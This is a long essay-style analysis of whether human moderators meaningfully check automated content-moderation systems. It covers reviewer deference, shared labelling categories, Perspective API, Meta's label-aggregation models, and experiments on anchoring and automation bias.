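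In *How Millions of Douyin Users Decide What Stays and What Disappears*, the reporter Guan (2025) describes passing an identity check and a multiple-choice test on the platform's policies, then receiving 20 short videos a day. The question was always whether Douyin should recommend the video to others. The dashboard listed 5.96 million community reviewers. Guan found about half of the first week's 140 videos too ambiguous to judge.

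Guan could not tell why Douyin had flagged a video, and saw other reviewers' votes only after voting. With no visible verdict to approve, this was not rubber-stamping in the ordinary sense. But the reviewers' votes didn't decide the outcome either. Only 41% of reviewers approved a video claiming that North Korean artillery had bombed eight American and South Korean tanks, yet it was still classed as fit for recommendation. Guan calls the scheme an "illusion of participatory content governance". That is one reporter's judgement, but it fits what Qiu and Luo found.

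Volunteers like Guan could judge each video for themselves and still change very little. They never saw a verdict from the machine, so hiding it, the obvious way to keep reviewers from deferring to it, would not help them.

Showing reviewers the vote could also teach them to predict the majority, which is another kind of deference. A volunteer who judges disputes on a Chinese food delivery app told Sixth Tone that she often felt she was guessing what most people thought instead of using her own judgement. Zhao and Hu (2025) found that Weibo, a Chinese social network, used volunteer jurors' votes, which were usually one-sided, to endorse its final decisions. That comes close to Wagner's claim about appearances, but it concerns volunteers. The paid reviewers whom Zhao and Zhang studied on other Chinese platforms could overrule software and prompt changes to the models.

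### The people already in the loop

SHARE Foundation's *Forgotten humans-in-the-loop*, an essay by the researcher Ilya Lobanov, criticises the debate from the standpoint of labour. David Kaye, a former United Nations expert on free expression, had urged platforms to keep a human in the loop when they automate enforcement of hate speech rules. Lobanov replies that people never left the loop. Board members set the rules, engineers choose the algorithms, reviewers settle uncertain cases and appeals, and users report posts. Other people label training images for small payments.

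Some of those people work through Toloka, a platform run by the Russian company Yandex. In one task they sorted images into six categories, including "pornography", "violence", "hinting" and "doesn't contain porn", and a tutorial showed them what counted as "hinting". Their answers can influence many later decisions, but the workers cannot add a category.

Lobanov's account raises the question of what each person in the chain can change. It also makes Wagner's claim about appearances harder to accept as it stands. Wagner himself says that platforms hide their human labour to look like neutral technology. They can hardly also use reviewers for show, unless they advertise that humans review content but keep quiet about who does it and how.

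There is some evidence of this. Gupta and colleagues report that reviewers often work under strict non-disclosure agreements. Silver (2018) admitted in a company post, *Who Reviews Objectionable Content on Facebook*, that Facebook had said little about its reviewers, partly for their safety. Neither fact establishes a motive. By December 2018 Facebook had more than 30,000 people working on safety and security, about half of them reviewers, which is a large number to employ for appearances. The simpler explanation, which Wagner also accepts in part, is that Facebook needed them for work its software could not do.

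His suspicion is more convincing about companies' public statements. For example, Meta's assurance that AI does not replace human judgement can be true no matter how few decisions people still change.

### How well the description of Facebook holds up

Wagner did not study Facebook's review offices himself. He bases his account of the work mainly on a 2012 magazine article, a 2016 German radio report, a 2017 book and Sarah T. Roberts's doctoral research from 2014. He cites no source for the claim that a second algorithm checks reviewers' decisions.

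Silver, then Facebook's vice president of operations, described a different process, in which the company audited a sample of reviewers' decisions every week and audited the auditors as well. New reviewers had at least 80 hours with a live instructor, and could pass difficult posts to specialists. She denied that they had to review a set number of posts, and said the company encouraged them to take the time they needed.

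Facebook was answering its critics, so its account is better evidence of its official procedures than of how reviewers work on an ordinary shift. Later reports, including the findings of Gupta and colleagues, support Wagner on time pressure. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *What is content moderation?* (2024) describes reviewers working to strict targets on a constant feed of posts.

Wagner's account of flagging is more doubtful. He writes in one place that users had flagged the images, and in another that algorithms had identified the content. Around the time he was writing, much of the flagging still came from users. Manila Bulletin (2018) reported that Facebook received more than a million user reports a day and that people were still the first line of defence. In May 2018, Facebook (2018) published its first figures on the share of content it acted on that its technology had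 found before users reported it. For hate speech, the share was 38% in the first quarter of the year, according to *Facebook Removed 2.5 Million Pieces of Hate Speech in the First Quarter* (Reisinger, 2018). That figure covers only hate speech that Facebook removed, so it doesn't show what a typical queue looked like.

This matters for the argument because a reviewer who opens a post that only users have reported has no classifier's verdict to copy. The reviewer might defer to the people who complained, but that is a different problem. Wagner's first step still holds, since software counted the complaints and ordered the queue, but this gave the software control over what reviewers looked at rather than what they concluded.

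Facebook then moved closer to Wagner's description. King and Gotimer (2020), in *How We Review Content*, announced that the company would use automated systems first for more content across all types of violations. Reviewers would see fewer minor reports and spend more time on appeals, and on training the automated systems and measuring their quality. Producing data for software, which was Wagner's critical description of the job, was now officially part of it. But reviewers would also spend more time on decisions that users had challenged, where they have the most reason to take a fresh look.

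Even where software does all the flagging, a reviewer who works fast is not necessarily copying its verdict. Silver points out that a reviewer can usually recognise nudity within seconds, and someone who does so has made their own judgement. Another reviewer might spend ten minutes finding reasons to agree with the software's score. Timing alone cannot show whether a reviewer judged independently, so a researcher would have to change the software's verdict, leave the post the same and see whether the reviewer's decision changed.

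The comparison with coding has the same weakness. Researchers often have two people code the same material separately and then compare the results, which is only worth doing if each has read it for themselves. Coders can therefore be independent of each other, and of any machine, without helping to choose the codes. Silver described a similar ideal for Facebook, where in theory two people reviewing the same posts "would always make the same decision". They could do this without seeing a score, as long as both applied the company's definitions in the same way.

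## The view that people and machines share one set of categories

According to the third view, reviewers and classifiers share one set of categories, because both apply definitions that policy staff wrote and each learns from the other's past decisions. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether a moderation decision is human or machine. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, reached this position after studying how one widely used classifier was built. They argue that opposing "human" to "machine" obscures the many ways the two combine in a working system.

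If this view is right, hiding the software's score from reviewers or giving them more time will achieve less than critics of rubber-stamping hope, since reviewers will still choose from the same list of violations. The view is mainly that reviewers lack categories independent of the software's, but also that people and software with shared training will tend to misjudge the same posts.

### How a vote becomes a score

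Suppose a gay man writes about his friends, "My fellow queers are late again, as usual." A platform asks five annotators whether the post is hateful under its policy staff's definition. Three say yes, because the post uses a word that can be an insult and complains about a group. Two say no, because they read it as affectionate teasing. The platform keeps the majority's answer, so the training data records the post as "hateful", just as it would if all five had said yes.

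Engineers train a classifier on this label and thousands of others. Months later another user makes a similar joke, and the classifier gives it a score of 0.83 for hate speech. The reviewer can't see from the score that two of the five annotators disagreed with the label on the earlier joke. The reviewer uses the same definition as the annotators and removes the post. The platform saves the decision as a new label, and engineers train the next classifier on two examples labelled hateful, both of which trace back to the same 3–2 vote.

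The reviewer may have deferred to no one, ignoring the score and reading the definition as the three annotators did. But if annotators see a model's suggested label while they work, the previous classifier's errors can also enter the loop through their labels.

The original vote may depend a good deal on chance. If 40% of the platform's annotators would call the joke hateful, five of them picked at random will produce a "hateful" majority about 32% of the time. Engineers can preserve some of the information about disagreement by recording "three out of five" instead of "yes", so that the classifier learns to give such posts an intermediate score. But a reviewer who sees a score of 0.6 still can't tell whether people disagreed about similar posts or the classifier has seen too few of them.

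### An early test of inherited norms

Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, tested whether a classifier picks up the standards of the people who label its training data. They used 100,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Ten crowdworkers had rated each comment on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy".

The raters disagreed a lot, even with others of the same gender. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.494 among men and 0.468 among women, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On average, women rated comments as slightly less toxic than men did.

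The researchers trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix, then tested them all on comments not used in training. The classifiers trained on men's ratings found 46% of the comments that men considered toxic and 42% of those that women did. Those trained on women's ratings found 47% of the comments that men considered toxic and 43% of those that women did.

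This gives only limited support to the idea in the paper's title, that classifiers inherit their trainers' norms. If they simply did, classifiers trained on women's ratings should have matched women's ratings best, but they too matched men's better. Changing whose ratings trained the classifier moved the results by one percentage point. Women agreed with each other less, which may have made their ratings harder for any program to predict. Binns and colleagues describe the gap as more false positives against women's judgements, but the rates they report suggest that the classifiers instead missed more of what women found offensive.

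Some of the difference between men's and women's ratings carried over into the models. The words most strongly linked to offence usually had more weight in the classifiers trained on men's ratings than in those trained on women's, which fits the men's slightly harsher scores. The researchers chose gender because the data made it easy to study, and did not claim to have found a general difference between men and women.

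Binns and colleagues also make a broader argument that doesn't depend on these numbers. Like Gillespie, they object that a classifier holds future speech to a standard from the past, and they add that it would do so even if every rater had agreed. A reviewer with an old rulebook does the same, but can at least notice that usage has changed.

### Perspective API and the tags of *The New York Times*

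The Wikipedia research also contributed to Perspective API, a free service run by Google's Jigsaw unit, which websites use to score comments. The main score estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment "toxic", meaning roughly rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. Rieder and Skop found that at least ten crowdworkers rated each training comment without seeing the conversation it came from, and that the developers merged the ratings into one label.

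A second set of scores was based on the work of professional moderators. *The New York Times* gave Jigsaw 16 million moderated comments going back to 2007, along with the tags its moderators had used to record why they rejected a comment. They had developed these tags for their own use, long before anyone thought of training software on them. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the paper, recalled that they would probably have made the tags more specific if they had known how the tags would be used. The moderators had put most rejected comments under a single tag, "inflammatory".

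One of the resulting scores estimates how likely the *Times*'s moderators would have been to reject a comment, and Rieder and Skop's interviews indicate that other news outlets use it. A moderator at one of those outlets who follows the score is, in effect, following the judgement of the *Times*'s moderators. It is hard to say whether that is deference to a machine or to people, which is the difficulty with the contrast Rieder and Skop have in mind.

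Jigsaw used another list to try to correct the software's biases. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments containing words such as "gay", because those words appeared often in the abusive comments in the training data. The developers listed 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia articles containing them as examples of harmless text. The terms covered ethnicity, sexual orientation, age and disability but not, for example, class. People had noticed a fault in the categories and repaired it, but only for the groups on their list.

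Websites could still choose how to use Perspective's scores. Some showed the score to their moderators as a tag, while the Spanish newspaper *El País* warned commenters before they posted. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation and let users send back corrected scores. So Perspective's categories were less binding on a newspaper's moderators than Meta's are on a contractor's reviewers. But Rieder and Skop worried that many publishers would end up with the same idea of a healthy conversation.

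Researchers adopted that idea too. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe the service as the de facto standard for automatically measuring toxicity, including in evaluations of large language models. Researchers who used it to check a new model's output were therefore comparing that output with the crowdworkers' judgements. Rieder and Skop asked in 2021 what would happen if Google ended the project. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026, and its users will have to find or write other definitions.

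### Rating the raters

Platforms know that people's labels are unreliable. Facebook (2020) described a system for dealing with this, CLARA (Confidence of Labels and Raters), which combines several reviewers' answers about the same post. It estimates how often each reviewer mistakes one category for another and uses this to work out the post's most likely "true" label, whereas a majority vote counts every reviewer equally.

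The joke about late friends shows how much differences in annotators' accuracy can matter. Three of the five annotators called it hateful. Assume that hateful and harmless posts are equally common and that the annotators' mistakes are unrelated. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, the joke is 80% likely to be hateful. If the three are right only 70% of the time and the other two are right 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 14%, so the minority is more likely to be right.

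Facebook used CLARA to decide when a post needed another review. If confidence in the estimated label was high enough, the post needed no further review, which saved up to 20% of reviews compared with majority voting. The system can also include a classifier's score as the answer of an "artificial reviewer", so the calculation treats both people and software as fallible sources of the same label.

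CLARA, Facebook's system, infers the true labels from the pattern of reviewers' answers, so a reviewer who regularly departs from the others will tend to look unreliable. That is reasonable if the reviewer is careless, but the same could happen to the only reviewer who knows how gay men joke with each other. Facebook acknowledges that some disagreement comes from subjective or ambiguous guidelines, yet the calculation still assumes one correct category for each post. According to the paper on the system, *CLARA* (2020), labellers typically follow a well-defined "protocol" and may make mistakes. If a reviewer disagrees because they think the protocol itself is wrong, their disagreement can only appear in the data as a mistake.

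Facebook also noticed that people's mistakes often go with the difficulty of the task, which a classifier's score can reflect. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty*, built this into a later model at Meta called Theodon. For a reviewer *a* and a post with classifier score *s*, the model estimates two probabilities:

- *ψₐ(s)*, the chance that the reviewer recognises a real violation.
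- *φₐ(s)*, the chance that the reviewer clears a post that breaks no rule.

Meta used the results to monitor reviewers and to calibrate the classifier, converting its raw scores into realistic probabilities. Reviewers' labels corrected the classifier's scores, while those scores helped Meta estimate how good the reviewers were. This is an unusually direct example of the loop described in the third view. The tests on Meta's data don't show how often reviewers and the classifier were wrong together, because the researchers simulated the reviewers' error patterns.

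Theodon's formula also assumes that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated once the true label and the score are fixed. If a training manual explains an idiom wrongly and every reviewer misreads it, their agreement will count in Theodon as strong evidence that they are right.

### Finding the same posts difficult

In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) compared 1,854 American adults with six reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. Each participant saw a hate speech policy based on X's and 15 pairs of invented social media posts, and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break the policy. Davidson gave the models the same pairs, then compared how long people took with how much reasoning the models wrote.

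People took 31% longer, and the models' reasoning was 51% to 306% longer, when the two posts contained the same slur or neither contained one, so comparing slurs could not decide the choice. When Davidson grouped the pairs by the slurs in them, people's average times and the models' average reasoning lengths correlated at 0.85 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For single decisions, the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19. So the same kinds of choice were difficult for both people and models, but the length of a model's reasoning was a poor predictor of how long one person would take over one pair.

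Posts that are hard for both people and machines can make review less effective, even if reviewers never see the machine's decision. The reviewer and the classifier in the earlier example each get 100 posts out of 1,000 wrong. If 200 of the posts are hard, and each gets 80 of those and 20 of the easy ones wrong, chance alone will make both wrong on about 33 posts, and the reviewer will catch about 67 of the classifier's mistakes instead of 90.

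Davidson's results make this arrangement plausible but can't confirm it, because the study measured agreement between models and participants, not errors. The pairs had no correct answers, and only one person judged each pair. On the fifth of pairs where a model reasoned least, it chose the same post as the participant 75% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. On the fifth where it reasoned most, they agreed 51% to 63% of the time, and random guessing would produce 50%.

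The participants never saw the models' answers, so deference can't explain the high agreement on easy pairs. The low agreement on hard pairs is more difficult to interpret. People and models may make different mistakes on them, which would support the case for human review. Or the choice may have been close to arbitrary, in which case two people might have disagreed just as often. The results also may not apply to reviewers, who are trained and usually judge one post at a time, because the participants were members of the public comparing two posts.

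Davidson suggests that platforms could use the length of a model's reasoning to choose cases for human review. Reviewers would then see the posts where they are most likely to disagree with the model, though the study does not show whether the reviewers' decisions would be better.

### One mistake and 215 appeals

Unlike a classifier, which generalises from people's decisions, a matching bank copies them exactly. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) gives the fuller history of the cartoon that Meta wrongly banked. In September 2020, during protests that followed a police killing, a Facebook user posted a comment with a mock version of the Colombian police crest, showing three officers beating a person on the ground. The comment stayed up for 16 months, until Meta's software matched it with an image in a bank meant for criminal organisations and removed it. By then it had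 been viewed three times, and no user had reported it.

Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters this kind of bank. If the safeguard worked as described, two people made the same error, so the second review made no difference.

Reviewers granted 210 of the 215 appeals against removals of the image, which is good evidence that they can overrule software when a user asks them to look again. But each successful appeal restored only one copy and left the image in the bank. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later the company had still not removed the image from the bank.

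In the case that reached the Board, however, Meta upheld the removal on appeal, though under its rule on violence and incitement instead of the one on dangerous organisations. It later said both decisions were wrong. A reviewer can therefore reject the category that software assigned and still keep the result. A simple count of overrides would leave out such cases.

The 98% success rate covers only the removals that users challenged. Meta verified the total number of removals but barred the Oversight Board from publishing it, so outsiders cannot calculate how many people lost a post and never appealed. The Board also notes that banks can provide guidance to people reviewing a matched image. A reviewer given such guidance may mistake an earlier reviewer's opinion for the system's output.

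Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes remedies including an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends action on a group of matching posts after a few successful appeals so that staff can check the group. Meta can also put permitted images in "ignore" banks, which stop software from removing them in future. Matching can therefore spread a correction as easily as a mistake, if someone moves the image from one bank to the other. Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks under each policy, saying figures for one part of the system could confuse people.

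### What the categories leave out

The cartoon broke no rule, so reviewers could correct the error with the categories they had. Their task is harder when the categories are the problem. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classification systems ranging from the international list of diseases to the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. They argue that every such system makes some things visible and leaves others out. Whatever fits nowhere ends up under a heading such as "other" or disappears from the record. Once a scheme is built into forms and routines, people tend to forget that somebody chose it.

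The *Times*'s "inflammatory" tag seems to have worked somewhat like an "other" category. Two moderators could have rejected comments for quite different reasons and recorded the same tag, and a classifier trained on the tag had no access to those reasons.

One objection is that people can notice what a list omits. A reviewer who shares a classifier's definition can still see that a post falls outside it, and much of what reviewers know didn't come from the platform's labels. Two of the five annotators in the example recognised the joke. Etim could see that the paper's tags were too coarse. A moderator using Perspective can read the conversation that the crowdworkers didn't see.

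This reply refutes the strongest version of the third view, that people who learn a platform's categories can no longer think outside them. It does not refute a weaker version, that the categories limit what reviewers can record. If the screen offers only "violates" and "does not violate", a reviewer who believes the rule is mistaken still has to choose one, and the next classifier is trained on that choice. The reviewer's objection makes a difference only if it reaches the people who write the rules, as some corrections did on the Chinese platforms that Zhao and Zhang studied.

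Noticing relevant considerations may not be a purely human ability either. Davidson analysed summaries of the reasoning of one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When both posts contained a slur that Black Americans have reclaimed, the summaries sometimes discussed its different meaning in African American English, and the model picked posts by white users. Davidson cautions that such a summary may not reflect how the model reached its decision, but it can still include a consideration that a score alone would not show.

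Language models may also change how much each label matters. PPC Land's *Meta's secret weapon against content chaos* reports that models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by earning rewards for good answers, needed only a few hundred examples to match or beat many models trained conventionally on tens of thousands. The loop between people and models remains, because a platform still has to choose and label those examples, and Meta has trained its own models partly on reviewers' past decisions. A label decided by a 3–2 vote has more influence among 300 examples than among 30,000, but a policy team can discuss all 300, which gives the two dissenters a better chance of being heard.

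### The facts that divide the three views

A high rate of agreement between reviewers and the machine fits all three views. Changing the machine's verdict on the same post would distinguish the second view from the other two. Reviewers' decisions should change with the verdict if they mostly confirm what they are shown, but should largely stay the same if they judge for themselves or apply the same definitions as the machine without copying it.

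Another test is to change reviewers' working conditions. If reviewers agree with the machine because of pressure, they should override it more often when they have more time and context and less reason to fear a low accuracy score. These changes should make less difference if the cause is a shared rulebook.

Reviewers' overrides also need checking. Defenders of human review have to show that reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, and that they catch a classifier's repeated mistakes as well as its occasional ones. If reviewers learned from the same flawed labels as the classifier, they will probably miss its repeated mistakes.

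It is harder to find out what happens when a reviewer applies a rule correctly but thinks the result is wrong. Accuracy figures usually count that decision as correct. The evidence would have to come from records of reviewers' objections and of the rules that policy staff changed in response.

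## Does seeing the machine's verdict change the reviewer's decision?

Seeing the machine's verdict could sway a reviewer through anchoring or automation bias. Anchoring is the tendency to lean too heavily on the first answer one sees, whether it came from a person or a program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias could lead a reviewer to remove a harmless post because the classifier flagged it, or to miss a violation because the classifier flagged nothing.

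People also err by trusting automated decisions too little. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research on this distrust, called algorithm aversion, which grows after people see a system make mistakes, even if it does better than people overall. A reviewer who overrides a classifier out of distrust judges the post no more independently than one who agrees with it out of trust.

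### What a test has to compare

Researchers can measure a verdict's influence by randomly splitting people into two groups, giving both the same posts and showing the machine's verdict to only one group. If 30 of 100 people remove a post without seeing a verdict, and 60 of 100 remove it after seeing the verdict "hate speech", the verdict has changed about 30 decisions. Those changes are improvements only if the post breaks the rule, so a good test includes some verdicts the researchers know are wrong.

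To see what we can learn from the machine's wrong verdicts, suppose a reviewer copies the verdict on a share *d* of posts and judges the rest alone, with accuracy *a*.

- When the verdict is right, the reviewer's accuracy is *d* + (1 − *d*)*a*.
- When the verdict is wrong, it is (1 − *d*)*a*.

The difference between the two is *d*. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time when the machine is right, and 50% of the time when it is wrong, therefore behaves like someone who copies 40% of its verdicts. But a verdict can also persuade real reviewers, or draw their attention to a phrase they had missed, so the difference measures influence in general and only part of it may be deference.

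### How far suggestions pull people's answers

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers produced over 7,000 annotations. They read excerpts from group conversations about health and vaccination in New York, and chose from a fixed list of 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Like moderators, they had to fit short, often ambiguous texts into someone else's categories. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and the researchers kept a label if at least three of the five chose it.

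One group of annotators saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw labels chosen by the language model GPT-4. The first saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", the second saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and the third saw the labels already highlighted on the form. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
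|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The effect on each person was probably smaller than the jump from 40% to over 80% suggests, because a majority vote magnifies it. If each of five annotators becomes 70% likely to choose a label, up from 40%, the chance of a majority for that label rises from about 32% to 84%. This should worry a platform that asks several reviewers about a difficult post, because if they all saw the same verdict, their vote may largely repeat it instead of combining separate opinions.

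Schroeder and colleagues expected the suggestions to save time, but annotators averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's. So they do not seem to have accepted the suggestions just to finish sooner. Some of the extra time may have gone to rating how helpful the suggestions were, which was also part of their task. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that tested basic understanding.

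The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. The researchers graded it with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 when measured against the labels of people who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its list, although its answers were the same both times. In the same test, the score of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

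A platform would make the same mistake if it graded a classifier by how often reviewers agreed with verdicts they had already seen, and the mistake would spread if those decisions then became training data. The platform could also misjudge how common a type of abuse is. In the New York data, annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts when they had no suggestions and to 19 when they had GPT-4's list.

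This doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse, because the task had no agreed correct answers. However, the two models' labels matched each other more closely (F1 of 0.62) than either matched those of unassisted people. The models may therefore apply the categories in a similar way that differs from most people's, and annotators who saw the suggestions moved towards it.

### Whether people catch a wrong verdict

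In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave 450 participants in Germany some wrong advice. The participants acted as users reporting illegal content, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users do this. Each participant saw a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose which provision of German criminal law each illegal post broke.

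A third of the participants had no help. For another third, the form highlighted one provision and gave a short reason. The rest could read arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. The two illegal posts were variants of the same case, and everyone who had help received correct advice on one and wrong advice on the other.

Among people who saw a single suggestion, 86.7% chose the correct provision when the advice was right and 46.0% when it was wrong. By the algebra above, they behaved as if they deferred to the suggestion in about 41% of decisions, without judging for themselves. Among people who saw arguments on both sides, the figures were 82.0% and 74.0%, which puts the share at 8%. The same algebra puts both groups' accuracy on the remaining decisions at about 80%. On this rough reading, the groups were about equally accurate when they judged for themselves,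 and differed mainly in how often they deferred to the machine.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the form selected the wrong provision for one group but only showed the other group stronger arguments for it. When the advice was correct, the typical participant also took longer with arguments (236 seconds) than with a single suggestion (204 seconds).

Plausible mistakes in the advice misled participants most. They did worst when the advice named a closely related offence, such as public incitement to crime when the post was hate speech, and best when it named a provision unrelated to the post. If reviewers behave the same way, they will catch a classifier's implausible errors more often than its plausible ones.

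Two trained raters also scored the reasons participants wrote for their reports. When the advice was wrong, participants made worse choices, but their written reasons were not measurably worse. So a platform may not be able to tell from the quality of reviewers' written justifications which of them followed a bad verdict.

Beck and colleagues tested people on a more factual task, asking 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when rejecting one meant they had to supply the correct figure. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference.

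Participants' attitudes predicted their performance better than their demographics did. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than people who favoured automation. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may just work more carefully. Still, if reviewers differ in this way, a user's chance of getting a fresh judgement could depend on which reviewer opens the post.

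Beck and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that people who correct a machine's labels tend to make systematic mistakes, while the mistakes of people who label from scratch are more random. This makes reviewers' errors less independent of the classifier's, because a reviewer who accepts a wrong verdict repeats the classifier's mistake.

### A bare verdict that did not help

People don't always follow the machine. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, asked 232 people in the United States to judge whether conversations between a person and a chatbot were toxic. Each judged 28 conversations, seven under each of four conditions, and earned ten cents for every answer that matched the majority view of a larger pool of annotators.

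In all four conditions, participants saw how one group of annotators, college-educated Asian women of the millennial generation, had labelled the conversation. When they saw nothing else, 49.8% of their answers were correct, about the same as chance. When they also saw an AI's bare prediction of "toxic" or "not toxic", they got 48.2% right. With a list of features that software had found in the text, such as explicit insults, they got 48.0% right. Only a short explanation with a quotation, for example that the chatbot's reply "promotes violence", clearly improved accuracy, to 60.9%.

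The explanations came from a language model that the researchers had trained to add to what was already on the screen. If *Z* is the annotators' label and *S* is an extra signal, they defined the value of the signal as:

value of *S* = (best accuracy possible from *Z* and *S*) − (best accuracy possible from *Z* alone)

If the annotators' label already reflects insults, pointing out another one adds little, but pointing out that a politely worded reply encourages violence may add much more.

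The failure of the bare prediction is surprising, because it came from a model trained to predict the majority's answer and was in theory the most useful of the signals. Participants who always copied it would presumably have done better than chance, so most of them can't have copied it consistently. One possible reason is that when the prediction and the annotators' label disagreed, participants had no way to tell which to trust. They may also have had firmer views about offensive language than Sekwenz and colleagues' participants had about German criminal law.

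The gain from explanations is harder to interpret. An explanation such as "Promotes violence" is close to a verdict, and the study included no deliberately false explanations, so we can't tell whether participants weighed the reason or just followed it. Some participants also benefited much more than others. Because "correct" meant agreeing with most annotators, participants lost ten cents for siding with the minority, even when they had good grounds.

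The single suggestion in the German experiment also came with a reason, and people often followed the suggestion when it was wrong. Together, the two experiments suggest that a language model that explains its verdict may influence reviewers more than a classifier that shows only a score, whether or not the verdict is right.

### When a verdict displaces other cues

Reviewers who see no machine verdict may still rely on something other than the content. Wikipedia volunteers check lists of recent edits and undo, or revert, the bad ones. There are too many edits to study closely, so volunteers use cues such as whether the editor has registered an account. An optional tool adds another cue by putting a coloured flag beside edits that score above certain thresholds on ORES, a classifier that estimates how likely each edit is to be damaging.

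*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) used these thresholds to study 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. An edit that scores just below a threshold should be about as good as one just above it, but only the second gets the flag, so if reverts jump at the threshold, the flag is probably the cause. The researchers therefore looked only at edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of edits that volunteers reverted just below and just above it.

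| Flag | All editors | Unregistered editors | Registered editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | about 6% → 17% | 13.5% → 19.2% | 4.6% → 14.3% |
| "Likely damaging" | about 25% → 47% | 33.5% → 50.2% | 15.5% → 44.5% |

A third flag, "very likely damaging", raised the revert rate from about 73% to 80%. TeBlunthuis and colleagues are less sure of this result because in some editions bots automatically revert edits that score above the flag's threshold.

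The flags narrowed the gap between revert rates for unregistered and registered editors. Near the "likely damaging" threshold, volunteers reverted unregistered editors' work 18 percentage points more often than registered editors' work when it was unflagged, but less than 6 points more often when it was flagged. Volunteers seem to have relied on the flags in place of some of their suspicion of unregistered editors, even though ORES was itself biased against those editors. But at the lowest threshold, the flags widened the gap between registered editors with and without a profile page. Reverts rose from 5.6% to 18.1% for those without one, who are often newcomers, and only from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with one.

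To find out whether the flags led to unfair reverts, TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often a third person undid a revert. For unregistered editors near the "likely damaging" threshold, this happened to 3.08% of reverts without a flag and 2.81% with one. They interpret the lower rate as evidence of greater fairness. But the flag also led to many more reverts. Multiplying the revert rate by the share of reverts undone gives about 10 contested reverts per 1,000 edits without a flag and 14 with one, so more editors lost work that somebody else thought worth keeping. The third person may also have seen the flag and hesitated to restore the edit.

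A flag both draws volunteers' attention to an edit and suggests how to judge it, and the figures cannot separate these effects. If volunteers rarely opened unflagged edits, much of the jump comes from which edits they looked at, not from deference to the machine. Paid reviewers have to decide on whatever is in their queue, so a verdict on their screens could affect only how they judge it.

*Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) also found that advice weakened some biases and strengthened others. The experiment used disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese app for reviewing restaurants and other local businesses. Fifty participants each read 70 pairs of complaints and replies and said which side they supported. Half also saw a suggestion with reasons, which they believed came from AI. The researchers had prepared it from the votes and comments of people who had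 judged the same disputes on the app.

The researchers altered the disputes in ten ways to see what would sway people. Without advice, participants sided more with the merchant when either side appealed to platform rules, threatened consequences, brought up compensation, used technical language or padded its statement. This often happened even when the customer had used the tactic.

The supposed AI advice weakened four of these five effects, and technical language no longer had a detectable effect. In disputes containing a threat, for example, support for the customer was 12 percentage points higher among people who saw advice. But the advice strengthened the effect of appealing to platform rules. It also introduced a new bias towards statements containing a web link, even though the links led nowhere. One participant said that citations seemed more trustworthy "given the verification by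 AI", but nobody had verified them.

Anchoring may explain some of the improvement. The advice favoured the same side whether or not the researchers had added a threat, so anyone who relied on it would react less to the threat. Relying on the advice helped because it was carefully prepared, and Li and colleagues did not test bad advice. With ten comparisons in each group of 25 people, some of the smaller effects could also be due to chance.

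The experiment doesn't show how much the label "AI" mattered either, because no group saw the same advice attributed to a human. Schroeder and colleagues came closer to testing this when they showed one list labelled "from AI" and one unlabelled. People adopted most of the suggestions either way, which suggests anchoring can occur without special trust in machines.

### From crowdworkers to paid reviewers

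None of these researchers tested paid reviewers on their usual queue, and professionals may respond differently. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares earlier experiments and reports that most of those that found automation bias used crowdworkers, or experts doing something outside their normal work. When experts did tasks that matched their real jobs, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent.

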